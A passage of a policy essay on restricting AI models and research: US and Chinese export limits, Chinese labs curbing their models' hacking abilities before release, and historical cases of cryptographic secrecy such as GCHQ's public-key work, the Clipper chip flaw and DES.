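An AI model's foreign users are difficult to separate from its domestic ones. After the White House banned foreign access to Mythos in 2026, Anthropic cut off all users, according to Huang and Li of the Wall Street Journal. The White House later allowed some users back.

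China gained influence by giving its models away, but it is now considering its own restrictions. Huang and Li reported in July that officials had discussed with Chinese laboratories whether research papers and open models could help adversaries and be used as weapons against China. They had some reason to worry, since Western laboratories have adopted Chinese techniques for using computing power more efficiently. The options discussed included stricter review before release, delays, and limits on foreign users of models that contain sensitive technology.

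In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models might also face limits on use abroad. The journalists Ding and Anderson found that developers have already become more careful. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of Hy4 before releasing it, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. A month earlier, CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

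Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain. Xiaojian Li, who founded a Chinese AI safety company, calls the method a good balance of cost and effectiveness but says it isn't perfect.

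These steps protect people outside China as well as inside it, because anyone who downloads a model can use it to attack people in any country. Stricter limits on papers would hurt Western engineers and Western analysts, who learn from Chinese technical reports how agents misbehave in China. Chinese companies have a commercial reason to resist, since foreign customers came to them largely for cheap models they could download and modify.

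### Classification

Classification is the most complete restriction, and in the United States it applies mainly to information that the government produces, owns or controls. An authorised official classifies information after deciding that its disclosure would damage national security, and revealing it without permission can lead to prison. The government can also restrict some private work, for example through a patent secrecy order like the one Davida received. As with the silence over nuclear fission, secrecy lasts only until somebody else makes the same discovery.

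James Ellis and Clifford Cocks at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out by 1973 how two people could exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ classified the work. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it, and much of internet commerce came to depend on it. GCHQ acknowledged only in 1997 that its staff had found the method first. Classification gave Britain a lead of about four years, which it hardly used, and kept it from taking any part in developing the technology.

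Classifying a design also makes it harder for outsiders to find its mistakes. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a telephone encryption chip, Clipper, that would let investigators with legal authority listen in. The encryption method was secret, and a panel of five outside experts vouched for it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a prototype and found that its check on the investigators' access code was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values. A user could try random codes until a false one passed, usually in under an hour, and then talk in private. The panel had concentrated on the encryption, but the flaw was in another part of the system.

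### How much secrecy costs

Secrecy harms defenders least when they can act without knowing the details. A bank can replace its old codes without knowing the weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI found, so withholding the method for a while seems reasonable. The bank does need to believe the warning, and it helped that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics. The health officials who tracked H5N1, by contrast, needed the details to do their work.

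Restrictions can also weaken defences long after their purpose has gone. Under the American export rules of the 1990s, companies built deliberately weak encryption into products for foreigners. The US government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many programs kept the weak option. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force browsers to use it when connecting to a large share of secure websites, including the NSA's public site.

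Secrecy can also create suspicion, which is harder to measure. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM with the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and asked the company to keep some of its design reasons secret. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack that worked poorly against DES. IBM later explained that its designers had known of the method by 1974 and guarded against it, so the secret part of the design had made DES stronger. But the critics were right to distrust the short key, which the NSA had favoured and which made DES breakable by the late 1990s.

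A rival state has even less reason to assume good intentions. When the NSA urges the world to change its encryption and won't explain why, a Chinese official may wonder whether the agency has found a danger or wants everyone to adopt something it can read. The best answer to that suspicion is that the new standards came out of a public competition that foreign cryptographers could join. Washington offered no similar reassurance in the Mythos affair, and Huang and Li report that Chinese regulators took the affair as further evidence that governments need to keep tight control of powerful AI.
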